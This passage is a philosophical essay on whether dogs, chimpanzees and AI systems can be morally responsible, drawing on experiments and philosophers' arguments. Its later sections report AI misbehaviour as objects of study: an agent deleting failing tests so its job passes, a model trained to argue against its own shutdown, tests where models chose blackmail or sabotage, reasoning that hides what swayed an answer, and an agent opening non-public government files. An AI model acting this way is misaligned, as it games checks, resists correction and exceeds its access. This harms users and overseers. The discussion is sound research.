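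Of the 48 owners whose dogs had eaten the ham, 26 said their dog had eaten it, as did 26 of the 48 whose dogs had not. Half the owners were therefore right, which is what guessing would produce, and putting the ham back made no difference overall. A study of this size could miss a slight ability to tell, but would be unlikely to miss the confident recognition that many owners claim.

Ostojić and colleagues point out that the experimenter could have affected the result, because a stranger in the room might have made the dog forget its owner's command. When a dog ignored the ham, the experimenter sometimes tapped beside it, which the dog could have taken for permission. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with an automatic device. A dog might also know that the chops were forbidden and still greet its master cheerfully, so the absence of a guilty look is weak evidence that it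 didn't understand. But if a master scolds his dog until it looks sorry, the look doesn't show whether the dog took the chops.

### Words and intentions

Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, cites studies in which dogs understood about 30 words on average, including "No!" and "Bad dog!", and a few intensively trained dogs understood between 200 and 1,000. Dogs also use a speaker's tone and facial expression to work out what the speaker wants. When Peter Cook and his colleagues compared praise with food, 13 of 15 dogs liked praise at least as much as food. After a scolding, dogs often approach and gaze at the person who scolded them, wagging their tails. Simoneau-Gilbert concludes that dogs value their relationships with people, grasp basic expectations and want to please.

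Like the guilty look, the attempts at reconciliation follow a scolding and may have nothing to do with the misdeed. "No!" could also work on a dog purely as a sign that shouting is about to start. Dogs also take only limited information from a human face. *Current Perspectives in Cognitive Processing by Domesticated Animals* describes an experiment by Enikő Kubinyi and her colleagues with twelve dogs that all preferred a toy to a bracelet. When their owners looked at the toy with disgust and at the bracelet with delight, then told them to fetch, the dogs brought the toy.

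Resentment depends on telling contempt from accident, which dogs can do rather well. In 2021 Britta Schünemann and her colleagues had an experimenter pass treats to dogs through a gap in a transparent partition. Sometimes she withheld a treat on purpose, and sometimes she tried to pass it but dropped it or found the gap blocked. The dogs could walk round the partition to get the treat, and they waited longer before doing so when she had withheld it deliberately. Christoph Völter and his colleagues reported in 2023 that 96 pet dogs were more impatient with a person who teased them than with one who was clumsy. Afterwards, the dogs showed no preference for the clumsy person, so although they had noticed the difference in intention, there was no sign that they resented the teasing.

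Even if a dog did bear a grudge, that would show only that it cares how people treat it. To be accountable for the chops, it would also have to see that its master has a similar complaint against it.

### Chimpanzees and the screaming infant

Chimpanzees are better candidates because they seem to react to how others are treated as well as to what happens to themselves. When a chimpanzee attacks an infant and the infant screams, bystanders rush over and harass the attacker. Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, asks whether this shows that chimpanzees follow a rule, using two conditions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Members of a group with a rule criticise those who break it, which they can do without words, and regard the rule as binding even when they have no punishment to fear.

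The primatologists Claudia Rudolf von Rohr, Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik distinguish several explanations of the bystanders' behaviour. The scream alone might trigger it, in which case the bystanders need no idea of what the attacker did wrong. Or they might be responding to the attack as a violation, with something like indignation, which would require some understanding of the infant's distress and its cause. The researchers think that apes can react in this second way, but that only humans share their indignation and condemn an offender together.

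One way to choose between these explanations is to show the attack to chimpanzees that have no part in it. In an experiment published in 2015, von Rohr and her colleagues showed zoo chimpanzees films of unfamiliar chimpanzees. The zoo chimpanzees looked much longer at the killing of an infant than at a hunt or a fight between adults, but were no more agitated by it. They apparently noticed that something unusual was happening, but it is harder to say whether they minded. They may mind only when the victim belongs to their own group.

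Musschenga accepts that some animals follow norms, and he doubts that a norm must involve shared indignation to be moral. He still denies that these animals are responsible. Much human behaviour is habitual too, but people can deliberately intervene when they notice that a habit is taking them the wrong way, as when a driver realises she is heading to her old office. An ape can interrupt its usual behaviour, but Musschenga thinks it cannot do so by deliberating.

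Garthoff judges chimpanzees much as he judges dogs. He believes apes very probably think, but he does not regard an animal's recognising its body in a mirror as strong evidence that it could be educated. So a chimpanzee could transgress, but it is less clear that any human should rebuke a wild one. Asia Ferrin, whose work Delon discusses, suggests that animals may be responsible to members of their own species and not to us, because we share too little of their social life.

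### Korsgaard, Rowlands and moral motives

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard would exempt both dogs and chimpanzees from moral judgment. She thinks morality begins with the ability to step back from a desire, ask whether acting on it would be right, and then act on the answer. On her view, a creature that cannot do this does neither right nor wrong, however gentle or vicious it looks.

Simoneau-Gilbert objects that Korsgaard's theory has trouble with children. She cites research in which most children under nine treated harming outsiders as more like a breach of convention than a moral wrong, so they did not yet see moral rules as applying to everyone. If Korsgaard requires that understanding, a five-year-old who comforts a classmate is doing nothing moral. If she requires less, she has to say how much reflection is enough, and why differences of degree matter so much at that threshold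 when they matter so little above it. As Simoneau-Gilbert admits, Korsgaard can still insist on a threshold, and the objection doesn't show that dogs are any closer to meeting it.

Mark Rowlands argued in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that animals can act for moral reasons without reflecting on them. His best-known example is a dog in Chile that ran onto a busy road and dragged another dog, injured and unconscious, to safety. As Delon reconstructs the argument, an emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate to its object, and distress at another's suffering is appropriate only if that suffering is bad. So when distress moves the dog to help, a moral consideration moves it, although the dog could never think "This is bad". Rowlands calls such an animal a moral subject. He does not consider it a moral agent, by which he means someone who is responsible, because it does not understand why its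 motives are good.

Rowlands also rejects the idea that motives become moral only when their owner can scrutinise them. The usual reason for requiring scrutiny is that it gives us control over our motives. But if the dog is at the mercy of its desires, a person might be just as much at the mercy of her thoughts about her desires, and adding thoughts about those thoughts would not help. Rowlands uses the term "miracle-of-the-meta" for the belief that an extra layer solves the problem.

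Delon thinks Rowlands's argument may imply more than Rowlands intended. On one popular theory, people are responsible for an act if it shows good will, ill will or indifference, and good will means being moved by whatever actually makes the act right. The usual example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery because Jim is his friend. Huck believes he is doing wrong, but most readers think he deserves credit. Rowlands's dog also seems to be moved by what makes its act right. So either it is responsible for the rescue, or its motives are moral only in a weaker sense than Rowlands suggests.

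Rowlands defends his distinction with the case of two ten-year-old boys who murdered a small child in England in 1993. He thinks they were too young to be responsible, but that nobody could deny their motives were evil. Delon replies that a court did hold them responsible, and that we may judge children's motives partly as a way of raising them, which is no reason to judge a dog's.

Delon says that his dilemma depends on the theory about good will, which Rowlands need not accept. Rowlands could say that accountability requires seeing another's claim as a reason, while the Chilean dog needed only to be moved by another dog's plight to have a moral motive. "Moral motive" would then mean little more than concern for someone else. This conclusion is weaker than the title of Rowlands's book suggests, though such concern is still worth finding in a dog.

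### Praise for a cat

Borchert and Dewey's *In Praise of Animals* would give the dog credit. It begins with Scarlett, a cat who went into a burning building for each of her five kittens and was found with burns over her body and her eyelids too damaged to open. On this account, anyone is praiseworthy for an act if it is the right one and the reasons that make it right explain why they did it. Scarlett's kittens would have burned, which made it right to rescue them and helps to explain why she did.

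Borchert and Dewey build on Nomy Arpaly's theory of praise, which Arpaly refuses to extend to animals. She thinks a dog's mind cannot keep track of things like friendship or respect for persons. Borchert and Dewey answer that Scarlett needed only to keep track of pain. They also think that if Arpaly raised the requirement, she would have to deny credit to Huckleberry Finn, who deserved it despite having the wrong ideas about what he was doing. On their view, people are responsible for more things than animals are because people have richer concepts, but people are not the only responsible creatures.

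Borchert and Dewey reject the objection that Scarlett acted from instinct. They say that biologists used that word for fixed patterns of movement that an animal inherits, and that no fixed pattern would have got five kittens out of a fire. This answers only a crude version of the objection, because a strong urge to retrieve kittens, together with some skill at finding a way through smoke, would also explain the rescue. To learn which reasons moved her, we would have to vary them, for example by seeing whether she would go back for another cat's kittens. No one can do that with a single fire, and Borchert and Dewey say that they use such stories only as illustrations.

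Borchert and Dewey also distinguish being praiseworthy from being owed praise, so Scarlett the cat can be praiseworthy even if nobody ought to praise her. This makes their conclusion easier to accept, but it also brings their notion of praise closer to attributability. The rescue may express what Scarlett cares about, just as cruelty may express what a psychopath cares about. Neither judgement implies that the cat or the psychopath could have recognised and met a demand. Borchert and Dewey allow that animals might be blameworthy as well. But taking the chops is wrong because they belong to someone else, and a dog that keeps track of pain and pleasure may not understand ownership at all.

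### Degrees of responsibility and punishment

Simoneau-Gilbert thinks moral agency has several parts, each of which comes in degrees, so it is a mistake to search for a threshold. Many mammals and birds catch one another's distress, and she argues that this gives them access to the badness of suffering. An animal that can also recognise when someone hurts another on purpose has access to what makes that wrong. Animals that live together come to expect decent treatment and express those expectations in anger, which others understand and adjust to.

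The first step is the most doubtful. In experiments published in 1964, rhesus monkeys could get food by working a device that also gave another monkey a painful shock. Most of them stopped using it, and one went without food for five days and another for twelve. But the monkeys may only have wanted to avoid seeing another monkey in pain. If a monkey could lower a screen and go on eating, its choice would help show whether it cared about the other's suffering or its own discomfort. Simoneau-Gilbert holds that an animal that catches another's distress has access to the badness of that distress, even without any wish to help. That may be so, but it would be strange to blame an animal for ignoring suffering that it experienced only as a nuisance to itself.

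Her account gives a sensible answer to the question of theft. Rowlands imagined a pig called Babe who steals turnips. He argued that if pigs were moral agents to some degree, we would have to punish Babe to some degree, and perhaps even take her to court, which he thought absurd. Courts in medieval and early modern Europe did try animals, most often pigs that had killed children. In 1457 a court at Savigny in Burgundy condemned a sow to hang but spared her piglets, because nobody could prove they had taken part in the killing.

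Simoneau-Gilbert replies that legal responsibility requires much more than moral responsibility, including some knowledge of the law. She also thinks Rowlands misunderstands partial responsibility, which she takes to mean being responsible for fewer things, not deserving a lighter punishment for everything. In an example she borrows from Paul Shapiro, we may blame a four-year-old for hitting his sister, but not for loudly pointing out a disabled stranger, because he can't be expected to see how that might hurt. Similarly, Babe probably cannot understand what is wrong with taking turnips, but she might understand what is wrong with biting someone who has done her no harm.

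Shupe (2021), in *Punishing Moral Animals*, takes the idea of punishment more seriously. He starts from retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve punishment, and argues that if some animals are moral agents, some of them will sometimes deserve it. He then explores whether humans are best placed to punish them. His conclusion depends on both retributivism and animal moral agency, so readers can reject it by rejecting either. Someone who finds it absurd to punish a chimpanzee for murder may conclude, as Rowlands did about Babe, that chimpanzees are not moral agents. Someone who agrees with Pereboom that nobody deserves to suffer can accept that chimpanzees are moral agents and still refuse to punish them.

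### When the dog complains

Behdadi argues that blame involves two roles, the one who complains and the one who must answer, and that a creature such as a dog may be fit only to complain. She gives the example of Molly, a dog resting on a couch when a visitor reaches for her head. Molly ducks and licks her snout. When he persists, she flattens her ears and tries to push his hand aside, then growls, and finally snaps at the air.

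A sceptic would say that Molly is only annoyed, as a man might be when he swears at a broken pair of headphones. Behdadi answers that anger can count as blame if it represents someone as having behaved badly and seeks a response from that person. Molly certainly seeks a response, since each warning gives the visitor another chance to stop. The experiments on teasing and clumsiness suggest that dogs can also notice whether someone means to frustrate them. But Molly could growl just to get the visitor's hand away, without judging that the visitor had behaved badly. Better evidence of blame would be if, long after both visitors had moved away, she treated one who had ignored her growls differently from one who had bumped her head by accident.

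The dog's owner has a reason to take her growl seriously whether or not Behdadi is right. If he punishes her for growling, she may learn to stop giving a warning. If Behdadi is right, the owner has also punished her for making a fair complaint.

### After the chops have gone

Only Rowlands's pig is close to the case of the stolen chops, so the advice in the table applies each view to that case and does not come from the view's author.

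| | Is the dog to blame for the chops? | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | No | Train the dog |
| Garthoff | No, though it may have transgressed | Rebuke it, if it understood the rule and can tell what the rebuke is about |
| Rowlands | No | Train it, and judge its motives without praising or blaming it |
| Delon | No | Reprimand it, and ask who left the chops out |
| Borchert and Dewey | Only if it can respond to the fact that makes the theft wrong | Settle that first, then ask separately whether to express any blame |
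| Behdadi | Probably not | Correct it, and listen if it objects to the way she does so |
| Simoneau-Gilbert | Probably not | Train it to leave the food, and keep blame for harm it can understand |
| Shupe | Only if it is a moral agent and this was a wrong | Punish it if it deserves punishment, and otherwise only train it |

On all of these views, an owner who comes home an hour after the theft can do little. Scolding the dog that late won't work as conditioning, and the dog will probably think the scolding is about her arrival.

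The views differ more over a dog that bites a guest. Korsgaard would still recommend only training. Simoneau-Gilbert thinks blame could be justified if the dog attacked without provocation, because it can understand that biting hurts and that people are angry about it. Behdadi would want to know whether the guest had ignored a growl.

Mistakes in either direction can harm the dog. Delon cites Jared Piazza and his colleagues, who found that people give an animal less moral standing if they see it as harmful, however intelligent or sensitive to pain they think it is. An owner who sees her dog as a villain may therefore care less about how she treats it. Simoneau-Gilbert is more worried about owners who expect too little of their dogs. She discusses a scene in George Eliot's *Adam Bede* in which the dog Gyp runs up to his master, Adam, and waits to be fed. If Adam had hit him instead, the blow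 would have hurt, and Gyp might also have suffered because he had trusted Adam to feed him.

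## Judging artificial systems

Scolding a dog may hurt it and may also train it. A programmer who sends an angry message to a software agent that deleted a test will not usually train the agent, because the message normally has no effect after the conversation ends. To correct the agent permanently, its developers have to change its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts its parameters according to how much reward each action received. The name comes from the psychology of conditioning, but that doesn't prove that the two processes are the same.

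### One step of reward training

Suppose the agent has only two options when a test keeps failing. It can delete the test or try to repair the code. A single parameter, θ, fixes the probability *p* that it deletes the test:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

This is a logistic policy, a rule for choosing actions that uses the logistic formula to turn any number θ into a probability between 0 and 1. If θ is −2.197, the agent deletes the test one time in ten.

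The simplest policy-gradient method, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, raises the probability of whatever earned a reward. After the agent has deleted a test, the algorithm changes the parameter to

θ + learning rate × reward × (1 − *p*).

The remaining tests pass, so the job counts as done and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the algorithm adds 0.90 to θ, which becomes −1.297, and the probability of deletion rises from 0.10 to about 0.21. Two more rewarded deletions raise it to about 0.37 and then 0.53, near what the Bush–Mosteller rule gave for a dog learning to sit. If the developers had noticed the first deletion and set the reward to −1, the probability would have fallen to about 0.04.

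A rewarded repair lowers θ, but only by *p*, which is 0.10 at first. Since the agent tries to repair the code nine times as often as it deletes the test, the two effects would cancel out on average if both options always earned the reward. But some repairs fail, whereas deleting the failing test always lets the remaining tests pass. So training gradually makes deletion more likely, which nobody wanted.

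The algorithm uses the reward to calculate a new value of the parameter θ, and the agent starts its next job with that value. A dog tastes its treat, but the agent does not have to observe the reward, let alone be given it as a reason to delete tests. The training still counts as operant conditioning if that only requires a consequence to have changed how often the learner does something.

### Slower than a rat

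*Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning* (Park, Islam and colleagues, 2022) argues that most reinforcement learning resembles evolution more than conditioning. A mouse can learn within a few trials to pull a lever when a green light is on and leave it alone when a red one is. AlphaStar, which learned to beat human champions at the video game StarCraft II, belongs to a class of systems whose training can take the equivalent of more than 200 years. What such systems learn is also brittle. One that had learned the game Breakout played badly when researchers moved its paddle by a few pixels. Instincts likewise take a very long time to evolve and can fail in unfamiliar surroundings.

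Park and colleagues propose a test they call a virtual Skinner box. Researchers would first train a simulated robot in basic behaviour, such as collecting food and avoiding predators. They would then add something new, such as a lever that is safe to pull only when a light is on. The robot would count as capable of operant conditioning if it learned what to do in a few trials, say fewer than ten.

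Evolution and reward training do differ in speed, but speed seems a poor way to separate them. Thorndike's cats needed about twenty trials, and the agent with one parameter needed only three rewards to pass a probability of one half because the example used a high learning rate. Evolution also works on a population, some of whose members leave more offspring than others, while reward training changes a single system according to the results of its own actions. A language model has learned to produce text from an enormous quantity of writing, so it usually knows a great deal before developers start to reward it. Its position is closer to that of the robot when it first meets the lever.

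Whether an artificial system's behavior is more like an instinct or a conditioned response matters little when deciding whether to blame it, because a learner can have either without anyone having given it a reason.

### Agents, habits and skills

A thermostat responds to its surroundings, but few people would say that it acts. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning do act, in a minimal sense that requires no emotions or reflection. He contrasts them with systems trained by supervised learning, in which an algorithm compares each output with the correct one. AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels pictures, learned this way. Its label for a picture of a panda has no effect on which picture comes next. But when a program trained by reinforcement learning moves left in a video game, it changes what it will face next, and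 it can learn to take advantage of this.

Butlin's example is a system called DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimates how much total reward will follow each action. After an action, the algorithm moves the estimate in the direction of an error:

reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (current estimate)

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a move earns no points but leads to a position in which the best action is worth 10. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for the move is 2, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. The algorithm therefore raises its estimate of a move that has not yet earned anything. The system comes to choose such moves because of what they lead to, so Butlin concludes that it has goals and is an agent.

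Such a system could still fail the psychologists' devaluation test, because it stores how much an action is worth but not what the action brings. If its designers made those 10 points worthless, the stored value of the earlier move would stay the same until further play corrected it. Until then, the system would behave like a rat that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. A system could pass if it predicted the result of each action and recalculated how much that result was worth. A system can therefore be an agent in Butlin's sense and still act from habit.

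In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer ask whether artificial systems could also have skills in Ryle's sense. They first distinguish abilities, which people and animals acquire by practising and adjusting to feedback, from properties like a vase's fragility, which the vase did nothing to acquire. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by following fixed rules, had only properties of the second kind, however clever its replies looked. Reinforcement learners have something closer to abilities, because feedback on what they do shapes them.

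These abilities also differ from ours. A trained system's abilities do not fade without practice, as a pianist's do, and it may fail in circumstances that would not trouble a person. Engineers can copy its abilities to another machine all at once. This copying complicates blaming the software agent, since a hundred copies could share whatever led it to delete the test, though only one of them deleted it.

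Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether a reinforcement learner could be reasons-responsive. A program may change its strategy after losing without understanding why the new one is better. They suspect that the difference between this and responding to reasons is one of degree, and that a system sensitive to enough features of its situation would have to represent some of them as reasons. Such a system would be responsible in one sense, because it would regulate its own performance by its understanding of how to do well. But it could do this in chess or coding while remaining insensitive to moral considerations, in which case it would not yet be morally responsible.

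### Telling a model something

Developers can also change a language model's behaviour without changing its parameters, by changing its prompt, the text they give it to work from. Suppose the software agent runs on such a model, and a developer writes in the prompt, "Leave failing tests in place, because customers rely on the features they check." If the agent then leaves the tests alone, the prompt caused the change, since the parameters are the same. Adding that sentence resembles telling the Cambridge students that one of their wires was disconnected. The old behaviour will probably return in the next conversation if the prompt no longer includes the sentence.

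Prompts make it much easier to test a model than an animal. A dog learns something from each trial, but a developer can start the model afresh every time and give it hundreds of versions of the same job. In one version, a failing test checks a feature that customers use, and in another it checks a feature that the company removed last year. A model that responds to the reason for keeping the test should keep it in the first version and might delete it in the second. The developer can also change an irrelevant detail, such as the project's name, and see whether the model's decision changes.

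Even then, the sentence about customers may be working only as a cue. If training has rewarded the model for leaving tests alone whenever the word "customers" appears, it will get both versions right as long as only one of them contains the word. Testing the model on cases outside its training would help settle this, but people outside the company seldom know what the training covered.

### Training on reasons

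Developers can also put reasons into the training itself. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried this with a trivial habit. They further trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on worked answers to maths questions, each ending with the final answer in a box. This training, called supervised fine-tuning, makes the model more likely to produce text like the examples. It gives no rewards, so it is closer to making a pupil copy out answers than to giving a dog treats.

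The researchers wanted to know whether the model would also box its answers to other kinds of questions, such as what to buy someone as a gift. In some versions of the training, they added a sentence to every example. The sentence was either "I always put my final answer in a box", with the formatting command in place of the last words, or a remark that the question belonged to a larger set of problems.

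| What the training examples contained | Boxed answers to questions outside maths |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| Boxed answers and the sentence about boxing | 94.5% |
| The same, but the algorithm did not train the model on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| Boxed answers and the irrelevant sentence | 62.5% |

Stating the policy made the model apply the lesson almost everywhere. A model that saw the policy sentence in various places among the opening sentences also boxed most of its answers, so the sentence did not have to come first. But the irrelevant sentence also had a large effect, which de la Fuente and Conmy say they cannot explain. Other filler sentences produced boxing rates of 21.5 percent or more.

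This falls well short of instruction. "I always put my final answer in a box" states a rule without a reason to follow it. The model did extend the rule to new cases, which is one sign that a lesson has succeeded, but a remark with no bearing on boxes produced more than half the effect. De la Fuente and Conmy also found that a model was more likely to box its answer if they began its reply with the sentence about boxing. They suggest that once the model has written the sentence, it tends to continue consistently with it, which a child could also do with a rule she had learned by rote.

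Their experiment on animal welfare comes closer, because the training answers contained reasons. One set of answers gave practical advice and explained why animal suffering mattered to that advice. Another made the same recommendations but gave only ordinary practical reasons. On 200 new prompts, models trained on the first set expressed more concern for animals, and they still answered programming questions normally. This is some evidence that the lesson spread to relevant cases, though the experiment measured what the models wrote, not how they would treat animals.

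A third experiment shows why arguments are not enough. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving and to argue for it by pointing to what a shutdown would lose, such as unfinished work. In one test, the model played a university help-desk assistant during a change of accounts. The user asked several times for a short note about an incident, but the model continued to recommend that the university keep it available. Like an indoctrinated pupil, it had plenty of arguments and kept making them when nobody wanted them. The researchers presumably did not believe these arguments, since they were creating an example of this behaviour to study. Scheffler would not have called that teaching, just as he would not have approved of the monster under the kerb.

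### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has tried something similar with behaviour that matters more. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that gave a model a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The original model chose the unethical option 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing that option in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the training answers also discussed the assistant's ethics and values more often, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

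A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked as well. In the test, the model had to act in a dilemma of its own, so the test differed from the training more than one kerb differs from another. This result is the best evidence here that a lesson about reasons can carry over to new cases.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. They may be right, but their better answers differed from the others in more than the presence of reasons. To produce the advice, they had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the company's account of how it should behave. Without the rewriting the rate was 19 percent, but rewriting can improve an answer in many ways at once. The large effect of an irrelevant sentence in the boxing experiment is also grounds for caution about attributing all of the improvement to the reasons.

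Explanations may also make a lesson last longer, as they should for the girl whose stickers have run out. Anthropic has proposed training models on documents that discuss a code of conduct and the reasons for it, before training them on examples. De la Fuente and Conmy took two models that other researchers had trained to behave less selfishly, one with such documents and one without, and then trained both on unrelated material. At its worst, the model trained without the documents lost 88 percent of the improvement, and the other lost 39 percent. They tried this only once with each model, and the model trained with the documents had also received more training, so here too the explanations may not be the cause.

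We would expect a person who understands a reason to still understand it after a few weeks of unrelated lessons. For example, a girl who has learned why cars are dangerous does not forget it while learning to spell.

### Irrelevant cues and unstated reasons

An agent that responds to moral reasons should not change its conduct when only its name changes. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, a story in which an AI system could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the system was called Claude than when it had another, randomly chosen name, so its conduct depended partly on a morally irrelevant detail. The researchers think the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and, under another name, behaved as it expected a fictional machine to behave.

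The reasons a model gives can also differ from what influenced its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but a fluent explanation by itself is poor evidence of what a model responded to.

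People are similar in this respect. They are often wrong about why they chose something, and an actor may behave worse when playing a villain, though he would normally know that no real research was at stake. So these findings do not prove that models never respond to reasons. The important question is whether their responses form the kind of pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require. A relevant fact in one prompt can change a model's behavior appropriately, but an irrelevant name in the next can change it just as much. To test for such a pattern, researchers would have to vary many moral reasons and many irrelevant cues together, in situations unlike the training, and measure what the model does as well as what it writes.

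### Punishment and programming

Robert Sparrow gave an influential argument against blaming machines in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers and the commanding officer may not have been able to predict or control this. Sparrow argued that the weapon cannot be responsible either, because a responsible agent must be open to punishment and a machine that can't suffer can't be punished. He concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible for such deaths and that armies should not use these weapons. Philosophers now call this problem a responsibility gap.

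Sparrow's requirement fits some kinds of responsibility better than others. A fine or a reproach would not hurt a friend who felt no pain or distress, but he might still see that he had broken a promise and make it up to you. Kasirzadeh and McGeer ask why we want wrongdoers to suffer. If we want them to suffer so that they care about what they did, we could correct a machine without making it suffer, as long as it had some other way of learning to take account of other people's claims. They do not expect this to satisfy everyone who worries about responsibility gaps, and it would not satisfy someone who thinks that wrongdoers simply deserve to suffer.

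In "Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents" (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that even a robot with every capacity that responsibility requires would not be responsible, because its makers gave it its values. They rely on Mele, who asks whether someone bypassed the learner's own judgement. That question hardly applies to a new robot, which, like a small child, has no judgement yet to bypass.

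Mele's other question, whether the learner could later give up what others put into it, seems to count more heavily against present systems. A language model may reconsider something during a conversation, and even reject what it said at the start. But if its parameters stay the same and nobody saves the conversation, it will begin the next one with its original outlook. A model like this depends on its developers for any lasting change, whereas the guest who grew up hungry has had years to change himself.

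### Cheese, grapes and reward functions

In the talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada makes a more general argument. A reinforcement learner needs a reward function, which specifies how much reward each outcome brings. Suppose a learner's reward function gives 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes. The learner will choose cheese unless it makes a mistake or doesn't know what its actions lead to. Learning improves its idea of how to get cheese but doesn't change how much reward cheese brings.

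If the reward function favours something bad, the learner cannot knowingly and competently do good instead, and it cannot learn to want to do so. Sripada concludes that the learner is not responsible for the harm it does, and that no agent built in this way is truly responsible for anything.

Sripada considers several possible solutions. Adding randomness would only make the learner less predictable. A higher-order reward function could let it choose between lower ones, but somebody would have to specify the higher one. Its designers might tell it to do whatever morality requires and leave it to work out for itself what that is. Sripada replies that they could just as well have told it to do whatever its selfish interests require, and then no moral conclusion it reached would influence it.

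The argument applies most clearly to an ideal learner that always maximises its reward function. A language model's reward function is used during training, and the finished model does not have to use it to choose what to do. The software agent, though rewarded in training for passing tests, may leave a failing test alone when a prompt explains why it should, even though it gets no reward for doing so.

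It is also unclear why an unchangeable aim should remove responsibility when the aim is a good one. A learner whose aim was to do whatever morality requires could recognise a moral demand and act on it. Most people would give Kate credit for her unshakeable kindness. Sripada also regards it as an open empirical question whether human beings are reinforcement learners. If we are, his argument excuses the developers as much as the agent.

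### Blame without resentment

Other philosophers think we can blame some machines, as long as we are clear about what kind of blame we mean. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) uses current theories of responsibility to work out how we can and cannot hold machines responsible, and argues that some could be blameworthy in the sense of answerability. We can ask the software agent why it deleted the test, and it will probably reply, but the experiment with the hints suggests that its reply may leave out what actually led to the deletion. An employee who gave a sincere but mistaken explanation could still be answerable. Before saying the same of the agent, we would need some independent evidence that it had judged anything to be a reason.

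Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, claim only attributability for AI systems. Their example is Travis, a taxi driver who cares about nothing but profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping would take time, his passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is watching, so he drives over the man. Travis's complete indifference is enough to make him blameworthy, even if he doesn't hate the man. Altehenger and colleagues argue that some current or near-future AI systems could show a similar lack of good will. They build on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory, which explains good and ill will in terms of what an agent desires.

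They use "blame" to mean a negative judgment of the system and disapproval of what it did. This blame involves no resentment or indignation, and it doesn't imply that the system deserves punishment or owes anyone a justification. That makes their conclusion easier to accept, and the argument that resentment needs a target able to recognise a demand does not count against it.

Indifference requires more than the absence of concern. A robot mower that runs over a frog has no concern for frogs, but nobody thinks it callous, because it cannot tell a frog from a tuft of grass. Travis knows that a man is in front of him and that the car will crush the man. A self-driving taxi that detected only an obstacle of a certain size would be like the mower. One that could tell a person from a sandbag, predict the injury and still treat it as irrelevant would be closer to Travis. Arpaly's theory should apply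 to a machine, as to a dog, only if it keeps track of what matters morally. The software agent may well know what tests are for. If its model of the situation also included the customers who would suffer from a fault, and it deleted the test anyway, there would be something to disapprove of.

Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies three conditions that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. Dai allows that a language model might meet the first two, but doubts that it has enough control over many of the harms that concern people. That doubt is plausible when a model only writes text and somebody else decides what to do with it, but less so when the model is an agent that can delete files itself. Dai would rather treat an AI system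 as the outcome of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims decided what it should be like, and ask whether that process was legitimate and reached the right result.

### Who blames machines, and who gets away with it

People blame machines. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues reported two online experiments in which people judged what a human or a robot had done in a moral dilemma. The participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one person to save several. When it didn't, they blamed it more than they blamed a human who made the same choice. In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2023) notes that systems that behave like agents may frustrate us when they fail to meet our expectations, and that this could become a problem as the systems grow more sophisticated.

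Such findings are evidence about the people who blame the robot. People angry with a robot may be as sincere, and as mistaken, as owners who are sure their dog looks guilty.

Altehenger and Menges (2023) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that blaming a machine can serve many of the functions of blaming people, which gives us some reason to do it. In a later paper with Schulte, they list three of these functions. Blame protests against what happened, signals commitment to the rules that were broken, and can start a conversation, if only with other people, about why the conduct was wrong. They recognise that blame could do all this even if the machine were not blameworthy, in which case blaming it would be unfitting.

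Blaming AI may also benefit the wrong people. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, objects that AI cannot be morally responsible and that the more we treat it like a person, the more easily its makers can avoid responsibility. Blaming a machine doesn't require anyone to blame its makers less, just as two burglars don't each get half the blame for a burglary. But a headline has room to name only one culprit, and a company has an obvious interest in suggesting that blame for the machine reduces its own.

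Several philosophers deny that machines leave a gap in responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI does not cause one. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener thinks the problem is an abundance of responsibility. In the case of the deleted test, somebody decided that the job would count as done when every remaining test passed, somebody gave the agent permission to delete files, and somebody may have released the code without reading it. Each could answer questions about what they did, even if none foresaw what the agent would do.

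### The files on the government portal

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. The company answered for the agent's actions at a parliamentary hearing in October.

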